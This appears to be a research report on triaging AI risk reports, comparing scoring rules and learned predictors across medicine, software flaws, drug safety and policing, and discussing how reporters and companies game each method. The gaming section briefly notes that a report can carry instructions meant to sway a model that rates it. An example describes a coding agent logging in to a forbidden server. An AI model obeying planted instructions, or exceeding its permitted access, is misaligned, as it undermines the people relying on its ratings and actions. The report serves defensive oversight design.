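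The same researchers then studied bail, using 165,000 cases from a large American city. Their rule used only the defendant's age and the number of court dates missed in the past, and it did about as well as models with 64 variables. Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers estimated that under the rule, 79% would be released without bail, about a third fewer people would have bail set, and 13.0% of all defendants would miss a court date. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released about half.

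These figures are estimates because of the selective labels problem. The researchers used a model to fill in the missing outcomes, then tested how the results would change if judges had acted on information that wasn't in the records. A hidden factor that doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date changed the result by only about half a percentage point. An office would need the same kind of check for the reports it never opened. It would know the outcomes for a smaller share of cases, since it opens one report in ten, while the judges released most defendants.

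### Machine learning against logistic regression

Medicine has the most evidence on whether flexible models are worth the extra effort. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) collected 71 studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that had tried both machine learning and logistic regression on a clinical prediction. The studies contained 282 usable comparisons of the two methods.

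The results depended on the quality of the comparison. The reviewers looked for five signs of an unfair test, such as giving the two methods different variables. In 137 comparisons, they found at least one sign or couldn't rule one out because the description was unclear.

| Comparisons | Advantage of machine learning, in log-odds of the AUROC | If regression scored 0.80, machine learning would score |
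|---|---|---|
| 145 at low risk of bias | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| 137 at high risk of bias | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |

The most common fault was in how the models were tested. Some researchers had tuned their models on the data they later used to test them, for example, and others had not tested on separate data at all. These mistakes tend to inflate the measured performance of flexible models more, because a model with more settings can fit more of the quirks of a particular data set. An office that compares a vendor's predictor with its own point score should therefore test both on reports that were not used to develop either one. Calibration got even less attention, and 56 of the 71 studies did not address it.

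The review provides less evidence about very large data sets and text. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and the median study had eight cases with the outcome for each variable it considered. Most of the neural networks were small, with a single hidden layer. The review also excluded models that used images, signals or other data with very large numbers of variables. Most AI reports are free text, which belongs in that category, so the review did not test a language model's advantage in reading them. It is relevant once someone has turned a report into answers to a dozen questions.

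### Six scores in seven hospitals

The closest medical parallel to triaging AI risk reports is the early warning score, which hospitals calculate repeatedly for patients on ordinary wards to spot those about to become dangerously ill. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six of these scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or went from there to intensive care. The researchers tested how well each score predicted that this would happen within the next 24 hours.

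Three of the scores are public point scores, including NEWS (National Early Warning Score), which a nurse can work out by hand from routine observations such as breathing rate. The other three are proprietary, and the researchers class them as AI. They include eCART, which is a set of boosted decision trees, and the Epic Deterioration Index, from the company whose software manages patient records for about half of American hospital beds.

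| Score | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | proprietary AI | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | public point score | 0.831 |
| NEWS | public point score | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | proprietary AI | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | proprietary AI | 0.808 |
| MEWS | public point score | 0.757 |

The best score and the second worst were both AI, so the label "AI" was very little help to a hospital choosing which to buy. The difference between scores is easier to see in their alerts. The researchers took two standard cutoffs for NEWS, 5 and 7, and chose cutoffs for the other scores to match them as closely as possible. Lead time is how long before the deterioration the first alert came, counted as zero for patients the score missed.

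| Score and cutoff | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients found | False alarms per patient found | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 73,761 | 84% | 4.3 | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 84% | 7.2 | 31 hours |
| Epic, 41 | 121,471 | 82% | 7.9 | 31 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 46,682 | 76% | 2.7 | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 51,491 | 67% | 3.6 | 8 hours |
| Epic, 54 | 37,996 | 54% | 3.2 | 1 hour |

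At the lower cutoff, eCART found almost exactly as many deteriorating patients as NEWS and raised 41% fewer false alarms. It gave nine hours less warning, but this probably matters little, since earlier research suggests that patients benefit from reaching intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria. At the higher cutoff, eCART was better on every measure. It found 1,473 more deteriorating patients than NEWS while alerting staff to 4,809 fewer patients. An office that can investigate a fixed number of reports would value this more than the difference in AUROC suggests.

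Epic's index at its higher cutoff had slightly fewer false alarms per patient found than NEWS, but it missed nearly half of the patients who deteriorated. For a typical deteriorating patient, it gave an hour's warning or less.

Edelson and colleagues suggest that eCART leads because its boosted trees can capture interactions between variables and because it has dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. Two of its most important variables, the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, are missing from the other five scores. The study can't separate the two explanations. If the inputs matter most, a designer could recover part of the difference by adding a question about trends to a point score.

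The ranking calls for some caution. Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson also has equity in AgileMD, which markets it. Hospital staff could already see Epic's index and the Rothman Index, while the researchers calculated the other scores afterwards. If a nurse saw a high Epic score and treated the patient in time, the study counted the alert as false. This is less worrying because the results were similar whether or not hospitals sent alerts to staff's phones. In two of three earlier studies elsewhere, Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS. One of them counted emergency calls by staff as deterioration, and staff who could see the index may have made some of those calls because of it.

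An accurate score helps patients only if staff act on it. Death rates among high-risk patients were lower after hospitals introduced an earlier version of eCART, and after hospitals in the Kaiser Permanente system introduced a different predictor. At the eCART hospitals, staff also checked vital signs more often and moved patients to intensive care sooner. The Kaiser study found no change in care that would explain the lower death rate.

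### What is different about AI reports

The advantage of formulas over experts is the finding most likely to carry over, because it appeared in so many fields and held even when the inputs were vague. But it applies only to combining a fixed set of facts into a prediction, and a reviewer who doubts a report can get new facts by asking for the logs. The evidence therefore supports using a formula to order the queue, but it is little help in deciding how to investigate a report once someone has opened it.

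The hospital results are harder to transfer because a nurse measures a breathing rate, while the facts in an AI report are claims, sometimes from people who are mistaken or who want something. The two reviewers in the MIT pilot read the same material and agreed on severity with a kappa of only 0.31. A more complex way of combining reviewers' answers can't recover information the answers don't contain, so an office should probably expect a learned model to have a smaller lead over a scoring rule than eCART had over NEWS.

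The hospitals also knew what happened to every patient, whether or not a score had raised an alert, so the researchers could count the patients each score missed. The office can't count its misses among the reports it never opens.

The number of cases also matters. The hospitals recorded 16,693 deteriorations in under five years, while the office identifies 144 serious reports a year. The office's numbers are closer to those in Dawes's study of 90 students, where equal weights beat regression. A company that handles millions of flagged conversations may be closer to the hospitals, provided it has reliable verdicts on a good share of them.

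Performance also varied across the seven hospitals, which were much more alike than two AI companies are. The AUROC of Epic's index ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, and eCART's from 0.87 to 0.93. Epic's index did worst at the hospital with the oldest patients. The performance of a predictor trained on reports about chatbots could drop by more than that when reports about agents start to arrive, and the office would be slow to find out.

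Updating scores as new information arrives is one lesson from eCART that could still be useful straight away. Hospital scores change with each new reading, while an office usually scores a report once, on arrival. A third complaint in a week about the same product would be the AI equivalent of a rising breathing rate. A point score can include a question about repeated complaints, if staff recalculate the scores of earlier reports when a related one comes in.

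## Evidence from queues of software flaws, drug reactions and police calls

Reports of software flaws, suspected drug reactions and domestic abuse are more like AI risk reports than hospital ward measurements are. People or institutions file them and most come to nothing, whereas a nurse measures every patient on a ward, whether or not anyone has complained. Researchers have compared simple and complicated ways of sorting all three kinds of report.

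### CVSS and EPSS

Many security teams patch every flaw with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more out of 10. Empirical Security, which develops the learned predictor EPSS, tested this policy on about 239,000 flaws with CVSS scores, using a month of recorded attacks. It then set a cutoff for EPSS version 4 that would find roughly the same share of the attacked flaws as the CVSS policy.

| Policy | Share of all flaws to fix | Sensitivity | Precision |
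|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | about the same | 47% |

The CVSS policy requires fixing about 121,000 flaws, and the EPSS policy about 14,000. Fixing a random half of all flaws would catch about half of the attacked ones, so CVSS did only about 1.5 times as well as chance. EPSS did about 12 times as well as chance. Version 5 of EPSS is more accurate still, so the gap has probably widened.

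EPSS's developers produced all these figures, and they test it on the same kind of sensor data that they train it on. The comparison is also open to objection because CVSS measures how bad a flaw is and was never meant to predict attacks, as Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) point out in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*. That is a good defence of CVSS, but it doesn't justify using CVSS to order a queue. Some teams have little choice, though, because the payment-card industry's security standard ties patching deadlines to CVSS scores.

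EPSS in turn does not measure how much damage an attack would do, so defenders often combine the two scores, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026).

### Was it the model or the target?

The test of EPSS version 3 that Jacobs and colleagues ran on attacks in December 2022 suggests that the first table should not be read as a win for machine learning over point scores, because the test included version 1, a 16-term sum that fits in a spreadsheet. It also included two rules that each consist of a single yes/no question. For CVSS and EPSS, the table shows the cutoff that best balanced precision and sensitivity.

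| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.7 or above | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| EPSS version 1, 16 variables | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43% |
| EPSS version 3, 1,477 variables | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Does the attack toolkit Metasploit include the flaw? | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| Is it on the US government's list of flaws under attack? | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

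Version 1 found about as many attacked flaws as CVSS for a fifth of the work, and anyone can recalculate its scores. Most of that improvement must come from predicting the right outcome with relevant facts, since its arithmetic is no more sophisticated than that of CVSS. Version 3, a larger model, roughly doubled version 1's sensitivity for slightly more work, but it also had more sources of data, so the larger model can't account for all of the gain. The Metasploit question was more precise than version 1 but missed 85% of the attacked flaws.

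A committee that writes a point score for AI reports could make the same mistake as teams that rely on CVSS. If the score's questions are about how alarming a type of failure is in general, the score may be a poor guide to which reports turn out to be serious.

Predicting next month's attacks is also easier than it sounds, because much of the task is recognizing flaws that attackers already use. In six and a half years, the sensors recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws, and attackers used almost 8,000 of those in December 2022 alone. An office reading a new AI report usually has no such record of past incidents for it.

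### New flaws and tied scores

A test on recently published flaws is closer to that situation. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication and used CVSS and EPSS to select the same number of flaws each. Among flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS caught 16 of the 40 target flaws and CVSS caught 5. Among those from the first three months of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3.

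The 2026 result is too close to mean much, because a different way of breaking ties could reverse it. The 2025 result is firmer, since no choice among tied flaws would have let CVSS find more than 9 of the 40. But EPSS still missed 24 of them even though it could select 1,919 flaws, and fewer than 1% of its selections were among the 40. Its precision was 47% in the developers' test, but attacks were far more common in that queue.

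Ties were a serious problem for CVSS. In 2025, 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule decided almost nine places in ten. The point score in the earlier example has the same weakness, because its four questions can produce only eight different totals. If 60 reports have the same total and the office has room for 20 of them, it needs a published tie-breaking rule as well as the published cutoff.

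Most of the CVSS scores in the test came from providers other than the National Vulnerability Database, the official American catalogue. Without those providers' scores, CVSS would have caught 1 flaw instead of 5 in 2025, and none instead of 4 in 2026.

### Scores that disagree

Anyone who uses several scores at once has to decide what to do when they conflict. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, the SSVC decision tree and the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with the product's history of attacks. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, about what chance would produce. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four.

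Part of this disagreement between CVSS and EPSS comes from the comparison method, which cut each scale into ten equal bands. An EPSS probability of 0.09 falls in the lowest band, although only about 7% of all flaws scored that high in the December 2022 test. Rank correlations, which avoid this problem, showed a weak to moderate relationship between the two scores.

Koscinski and colleagues also conclude that EPSS is an unreliable predictor. Of the 1,226 flaws on the US government's list, fewer than 20% ever had an EPSS probability above 50% before they were listed. Security teams use lower cutoffs, such as 8.8%, so this result exaggerates the problem. A more worrying problem is that EPSS had no score for 22% of the listed flaws before they were listed, and none for 142 of the 600 Microsoft flaws on the day the researchers looked. A predictor that needs time to gather information may be unable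 to score a report on the day it arrives.

CVSS gave 12 of the 13 Microsoft flaws that attackers had exploited a score of 7 or more, but it also scored more than half of all 600 flaws that high. SSVC's results depended on how much damage the user said a flaw would do to the organization's mission and the public. The researchers tried every answer. With "high", all 13 exploited flaws went into "Act", the most urgent outcome. With "medium", eight did. With "low", none did, and five went into "Track", which means patching on the normal schedule. The tree should work this way, because the same flaw can matter much more to a hospital than to a bakery. But it also means that two regulators could publish the same rule for AI reports and still give the same report different priorities.

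### Using scores in sequence

Shimizu and Hashimoto propose handling the disagreement by using the scores one after another. A flaw passes the first stage if it is on the US government's list or has an EPSS probability of at least 0.088. It counts as urgent only if its CVSS score is also at least 7. They tested this method on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies had publicly reported 90 of these as exploited.

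| Method | Urgent flaws, approximately | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or above | 16,200 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or above | 900 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| The sequence | 850 | 85.6% | 9.1% |
| The government's list alone | 105 | 86.7% | 74.3% |

The researchers emphasize that the sequence cuts the urgent work by about 95% compared with CVSS. But the government's list did better than the sequence on both measures with about an eighth of the work. The list's result is weak evidence about prediction, because the researchers used the version from the end of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. The list and the companies' reports also probably rely on some of the same public evidence.

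The results for each stage are still informative. The list and EPSS together found 85 of the 90 exploited flaws, but only seven of those came from EPSS alone. The CVSS stage then removed eight of the 85, and the researchers think two of those removals may have been mistakes. Anyone who adds a severity filter to a queue should count how many items it removes.

EPSS found 49% of the exploited flaws here, compared with 82% at the same cutoff in the developers' own test. The two tests measured different outcomes. The developers' sensors mostly record mass attacks across the internet, while companies' public reports probably include more targeted attacks. A predictor can be accurate for the outcome it was trained on and much less accurate for a related outcome that matters more to the user.

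### Ranking suspected drug reactions

Reports of suspected side effects are probably the most similar to AI risk reports. Patients and health professionals send in suspicions, often with important details missing, and most reactions are never reported. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden screens VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of these reports, which held more than 33 million by January 2025, according to *Dysesthesia associated with GLP-1 agonist therapies*. Its staff rank pairs of a drug and a reaction, rather than single reports, to find "signals", which are possible new risks that they should tell health authorities about.

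The standard way to find signals is to compare the number of reports that mention both the drug and the reaction with the number to expect if the two were unrelated:

expected = (reports with the drug × reports with the reaction) ÷ all reports

score = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

In an invented database of a million reports, 2,000 mention the drug and 5,000 mention the reaction, so the expected number mentioning both is 10. If 30 reports mention both, the score is log₂(30.5 ÷ 10.5), or about 1.5. Any score above zero means more reports than expected. Adding 0.5 to both numbers stops rare combinations from dominating. A single report where the expected number was 0.01 would score 6.6 without this adjustment, but scores 1.6 with it.

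This method treats a careful case history and an almost blank form as equal. In 2014 the centre replaced it with vigiRank, a regression with five inputs:

- whether the pair appears more often than expected, overall or within a group such as an age band
- how many of the reports are nearly complete
- how many arrived in the past three years
- how many include a written account
- how many countries reported the pair more often than expected

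Each extra report or country adds less than the one before, so even a very large number of reports isn't enough on its own to reach the top. The regression kept these inputs from a longer list and dropped some that experts value, such as whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, possibly because the database doesn't record them reliably. Two of the inputs it kept, the nearly complete reports and the written accounts, measure how much information the reports contain, not whether that information points to the drug.

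Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, give an example of a drug–reaction pair with eight reports from four countries. Three of the reports are nearly complete, three are recent and three include a written account. The terms add up to −1.45, which converts to a score of 0.19. The highest possible score is 0.34, and a pair with only an unusually high number of reports in its favour gets 0.023. The weights are public, so anyone with the data could redo the calculation. In this respect vigiRank is closer to a point score than to EPSS version 3.

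vigiRank's developers first tested it on historical data. They rolled the database back to the end of 2004 and took 264 drug-reaction pairs that the European medicines regulator had treated as possible risks between 2003 and 2007, mixed with 20 random pairs for each. The AUROC was 0.775 for vigiRank, 0.736 for the observed-to-expected method and 0.707 for simply counting reports. Neither improvement was large, and counting did surprisingly well.

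vigiRank did better in the test on live data. From May 2014, staff worked down the list from the highest vigiRank score, and 6 of the 194 pairs they assessed (3.1%) became signals. Between 2009 and 2013, when staff used the older method, 19 of 1,592 pairs (1.2%) became signals. Staff sent 9% of the vigiRank pairs to experts for a full assessment, down from 14%, but a third of those became signals, up from 9%.

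However, there were only six signals, and with five the difference would not have been statistically significant. The comparison is also with earlier years, and the centre had since changed its staff and working methods. Staff read the vigiRank list from the top, whereas under the old method they assessed every pair that crossed a threshold for the first time, so some of the gain may come from ranking itself. Nobody knows how many signals either method missed, because staff assessed only the pairs each method selected.

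The scores were also poor estimates of probability. Every pair that staff assessed scored at least 0.061, but only 3.1% became signals, perhaps because the developers had fitted the weights to an artificial mix of one signal to 20 random pairs. An office that copied this approach could order its queue by score, but it would have to recalibrate the scores before multiplying them by severity.

An AI office could rank pairs of a product and a type of failure, such as a chatbot and wrong drug doses, in the same way. This would help it notice patterns that no single report reveals. It would not help with a case like the Tumbler Ridge account, where there was only one flag about one user. The live test excluded any pair that only one country had reported.

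### Domestic abuse calls in Manchester

In England and Wales, most police forces send officers to domestic abuse calls with a questionnaire called DASH. The officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuser has ever strangled them, and then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. The questions are public, but the questionnaire has no points or cutoff, because the officer is supposed to use professional judgement. Among 28 forces with data, ten graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and three graded more than 80%.

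Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, used 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police to predict whether police would record another incident involving violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year. Such an incident followed 11.8% of calls. They trained models on 90% of the couples and tested them on the rest. The test set had 16,203 calls, and such an incident followed 1,917 of them. To compare the models fairly with officers, they had the models flag about as many calls as officers had graded high risk.

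| Method | Calls flagged | Repeat attacks found | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' grade | 1,380 | 215 | 16% | 0.515 |
| Regression on the DASH answers | 1,238 | 297 | 24% | 0.635 |
| Regression on police records | 1,331 | 450 | 34% | 0.683 |
| Regression on both | 1,339 | 483 | 36% | 0.702 |

Flagging 1,380 calls at random would have found about 163 repeat attacks, so the officers were only slightly better than chance. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Dashing Hopes?*, in which a regression on the answers gave only a modest improvement.

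In the table, the regression on the DASH answers found 82 more attacks than the officers' grades did. It used the same information as the officers, plus the grade itself as a variable, so this gain came from a better method of combining the information. Adding two years of police records, such as the number of earlier calls and violent incidents, found another 186 attacks, more than twice the gain from the better method. The questionnaire added little once the records were available, since the records alone found 450.

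Random forests, a more complex model than logistic regression, brought no clear gain. They found 456 repeat attacks from the records alone and 450 from all the data, compared with 450 and 483 for logistic regression.

Grogger and colleagues suggest several reasons why officers did badly. On its own, a yes to any question is associated with higher risk, but for several questions a yes lowers the predicted risk once the other answers are known, and nobody can keep track of that for 27 questions in their head. Officers may not learn whether their past grades were right, and no officer in the data had handled more than 282 calls. The answers are also unreliable. The form was entirely blank in about 10% of cases, and victims who said that the abuser had never been in trouble with the police were wrong about half the time. An office that sends a questionnaire to people who report AI failures should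 expect similar gaps and errors.

Some of the gain from records may come from predicting who will call the police again rather than who will be hurt. The rate of recorded repeats rose from 6.7% after a first call to 28.8% after an eighth or later one, but a repeat attack counts only if somebody reports it, and the number of earlier calls partly reflects how willing a couple or their neighbours are to call the police. A model trained on news coverage would similarly learn which companies journalists watch.

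Another possible flaw is that victims in high-risk cases receive protection, which may prevent the attack and make a correct grade look wrong. The researchers retrained the models without the high-risk cases, and the results hardly changed.

Much larger gains are possible if police flag more calls. The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, says that machine learning could identify up to 1,234 repeat attacks that DASH missed. When Grogger and colleagues trained a random forest to treat a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, it found 1,356 of the 1,917, but it flagged 44% of all calls, five times as many as the officers had. For a police force without five times the capacity, the table is more relevant.

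### What AI reports lack

The software sensors and Manchester's police recorded later attacks regardless of a case's priority, so researchers could count what each method missed. An AI office can't count what a method missed among the reports it never opens.

Security and medicine also have standard ways to name what is reported. Every published software flaw has a number, and VigiBase uses standard lists of drugs and reactions, so analysts can count how often a drug and a reaction are reported together. AI reports have no equivalent, so two reports of the same failure in the same product may be hard to match.

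A scoring rule may need only a few hundred known outcomes. The five weights in vigiRank were fitted to 264 signals, far fewer than the roughly 12,000 software flaws that attackers use each month or the 19,500 or so recorded repeats that followed the Manchester calls. The office in the earlier example, with 144 confirmed serious reports a year, would reach 264 in less than two years. It would still need trustworthy examples of reports that came to nothing. The vigiRank team took its examples from the official list of each drug's known side effects in 2012, eight years after the date of the data, and no regulator keeps such a list for AI products.

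The records that helped most in Manchester are the easiest for an AI company to replicate, because it already knows how many earlier flags an account has and how many complaints a product has drawn. But it has to be able to link related records. OpenAI didn't know that the Tumbler Ridge suspect had opened a second account, so a model that counted earlier flags would have started that account at zero.

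## How reporters and companies can game each method

Gaming means changing what a report says, or whether and how somebody files it, to change its priority without changing the underlying risk. Unlike hospital patients, who don't change their breathing to get a different early warning score, people who report AI failures choose what to write, and many care what priority their report gets.

### Who gains

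Reporters who want attention gain by exaggerating. Some want publicity or a reward, and others sincerely think the failure is dangerous and worry that nobody will read a sober account of it. Companies usually want to avoid attention, because an investigation takes up staff time and may end in a fine or bad press. They can describe an event mildly, leave questions blank or split the event into several smaller ones. A third party can flood the queue with junk reports to bury a real one, get a competitor investigated or waste the office's time.

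A company can game the score by splitting a report in two, without making any false statements. For example, the report about the coding agent that logged in to a forbidden server scored 5 on the earlier point score, one point above the cutoff. The agent's maker could instead file one report about the login, leaving the question about other customers blank, which would score 3. It could then file a second report about a weakness that other customers share, which would score 2. The office would open neither report.

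An office will catch exaggeration more often than understatement. An investigator who opens an exaggerated report soon sees that the risk is minor, but an understated report stays unopened near the bottom of the queue. If the office judged gaming by the cases it caught, it would blame users who exaggerate, even if companies were hiding far more.

### A known cutoff in Colombia

The clearest evidence about a points rule with a known cutoff comes from Colombia's welfare system. Between 1994 and 2003, local officials interviewed households, and a computer program turned their answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. City families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the national government gave local officials the formula. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that many more families then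 began to score just below the cutoff than just above it. This gap grew from 1998 to 2003, and it did not appear in household surveys where nobody had anything to gain.

Most of the cheating was in the recorded answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, the results usually matched the official scores and showed the same jump at 47. They also found about 415,000 people whose families had answers nearly identical to those of another family in the same place and month. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in a 1993 national survey. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31.

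The main advantage of transparent rules is that anyone can recompute the total, but this only checks the arithmetic. An auditor who recalculated those 45,000 scores of 31 would probably have found every sum correct.

The jump was larger where mayors faced closer elections, so officials seem to have cheated more when they had more to gain. There is weaker evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers and where there were more community organizations. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Applicants can also cheat without help from officials. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found families bunching at a welfare cutoff in the country of Georgia and attribute this to the households themselves.

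Among AI reports, the closest parallel is a company reporting its own incident, since the company, like the Colombian officials, fills in the form and benefits from the result. Manipulation would be harder to detect, though. The Colombian researchers had records for about 18 million people, so a jump at one number stood out. An office that receives a few dozen company reports a year, on a score with only eight possible totals, could not tell whether an unusual number of 3s was due to manipulation or chance. It would do better to compare each company's account with what users and journalists reported about the same event.

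### Fake signals for a learned predictor

Someone who never files a report can game a predictor that draws on public data. *Exploiting Trusted Systems* (Ikar, 2024) describes an attempt to raise the EPSS score of an old software flaw. Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, chose a flaw with few mentions on Twitter and no attack code on GitHub. He had ChatGPT write posts about it and created a GitHub repository, presented as attack code, that contained only an empty file. The flaw's score rose from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

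Ikar reports that the probability rose only from 0.1 to 0.14. These must be percentages, because a probability of 10% would have put the flaw in about the top 7% of all flaws. One patching policy that EPSS's developers tested had a cutoff of 8.8%, more than 60 times the final probability. The percentile moved so far only because huge numbers of flaws have probabilities close to zero.

The test covered only one flaw, and Morphisec sells products for prioritizing flaws. Ikar also introduced the posts and the repository together, so the test can't separate their effects. The repository alone may have changed the score, since EPSS seems to have stopped counting posts after Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026). A coincidence is possible but unlikely, because the flaw's score had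 changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

Version 5 of EPSS added another signal that people could fake. It counts how many times GitHub users have starred, copied or followed repositories with attack code. Akhoundali and colleagues, who proposed the measure, count each user at most once per flaw, but for technical reasons EPSS uses the totals without removing duplicate users. The researchers describe the worst case as a campaign of fake stars that would waste defenders' time on unimportant flaws, but they don't report that anyone has tried it.

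The signal is still useful. It drew the researchers' attention to a flaw that the official catalogue had rejected, and leaked chats later showed a ransomware group discussing the flaw. But because the signal is easy to fake, a designer has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Text that sways a model rater

A model rater reads the reporter's words, so a reporter can write text to sway it. The text might overstate the harm in ways that models tend to accept, or contain instructions for the model. In the bug bounty study by Feng and colleagues, models rated many reports too high even though the reporters had presumably written them for people.

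Wording that earns one report a high rating will probably work again, because the same model rates every report, while a group of human reviewers would react in more varied ways. Publishing the scale also helps reporters prepare, since anyone with access to the same model can use it to rate a draft before sending it.

The office can limit the damage as the MIT tracker does, by giving the model that rates severity a list of harms instead of the report. Misleading text can still put a false harm on the list, but a person can check the list against the evidence much more easily than a severity rating.

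### Raising the bar

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the finding that students whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its students, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

Their model has two players. One publishes a rule, and the other sees it and can alter their own case, at a cost, before the rule judges it. A favorable judgment is worth 1 to the second player and an unfavorable one −1, so the player alters a failing case only if the change costs less than 2. The first player wants the rule to be right about the original cases.

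Suppose an office rates how well each reporter has documented a failure, from 0 to 10, and investigates every report that scores at least 5. Suppose also that reporters will fake up to two points to get an investigation, but not three, because faking takes effort and risks embarrassment. Reports that deserve a 3 or a 4 will then get through. If the office raises the cutoff to 7, a report that deserves a 5 can still reach it with two fake points, but one that deserves a 4 would need three, so the office again investigates the reports it wanted.

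Raising the cutoff to offset cheating works only if everybody cheats. An honest reporter with a 5 or a 6 now misses the cutoff, although the office designed the rule to catch those reports. A higher cutoff might be acceptable for loan applicants, who all want the loan, but many people who report AI failures are doing the office a favour and have no reason to study its rule.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost, including the one in this example. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming, and it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers gamed only a little. Their cost estimates reflected how much each change would hurt the spammer. For example, removing a link to malicious software is easy but defeats the purpose of the message.

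### Why an input that people can fake should count for less

Some people are much better at padding reports than others, so a high score might mean a serious report or a skilled writer. Björkegren and colleagues credit the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik with showing how such differences muddle the information in a signal. If everyone padded their reports equally, padding would do little harm, because the office could subtract the same amount from every score.

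A small model shows what this does to the weights. Suppose the office uses one input, such as how detailed a report is, and measures it so that its standard deviation is 1. Suppose the best weight for predicting seriousness would also be 1 if nobody gamed it. If the office gives the input a weight of w, the reward for padding rises with w, and each reporter pads by w × g, where g is how easily that reporter can pad. If g is unrelated to how serious the report is or how detailed it would otherwise have been, gaming adds this much to the average squared error:

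extra error = (1 − w)² + w⁴ × (variance of g)

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to a useful input. The second is the noise from unequal padding, and it grows quickly with w because a bigger weight encourages more padding and also makes the padding count for more. If the variance of g is 1, the results are:

| Weight | Loss from underusing the input | Noise from padding | Extra error |
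|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (the best) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this case, the best weight for the input is a little over half the weight fitted to ungamed data. Keeping the full weight is as bad as dropping the input. An ordinary regression on past reports would not produce the lower weight, because it relies on people continuing to write reports the same way.

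Gaming can improve triage if it is easier for people with serious reports than for others. Someone who really saw an agent break into a server can usually produce a log of it, so a question about logs may separate real cases from invented ones better once reporters learn that logs matter.

### Paying people to cheat in Kenya

The best test of this idea took place in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that estimate their creditworthiness from how they use their phones, and some have learned how to raise their limits. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app that paid people instead of lending to them. An earlier version of the paper reports 1,557 participants.

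The researchers first paid participants to change one habit at a time, for example three shillings for each text message they sent. This showed how hard each habit was to fake. Sending more texts was much easier than making more calls, and simple measures, such as average call length, were easier to fake than complex ones, such as variation in call length. The 2020 version estimated that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of skill as for someone at the 10th.

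The app then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also got a plain-language version of the formula and a calculator for testing it. The researchers compared a standard rule with a "strategy-robust" one, which gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake.

Publishing the formula cut the performance of the standard rules by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The paper's 2026 appendix gives the errors that the researchers' model predicts for the income rule, in dollars of payout:

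| Rule | Formula secret | Formula public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, with costs estimated from a survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, with costs measured in the experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

The robust rule loses almost nothing while the formula is secret. The middle row may be the most useful for an AI office, which can't pay people to file fake reports as a test. The researchers surveyed people about how they would respond to payments, and the answers were good enough to recover about four-fifths of the benefit. An office could similarly ask experienced investigators which answers are easiest to fake and reduce the points for those.

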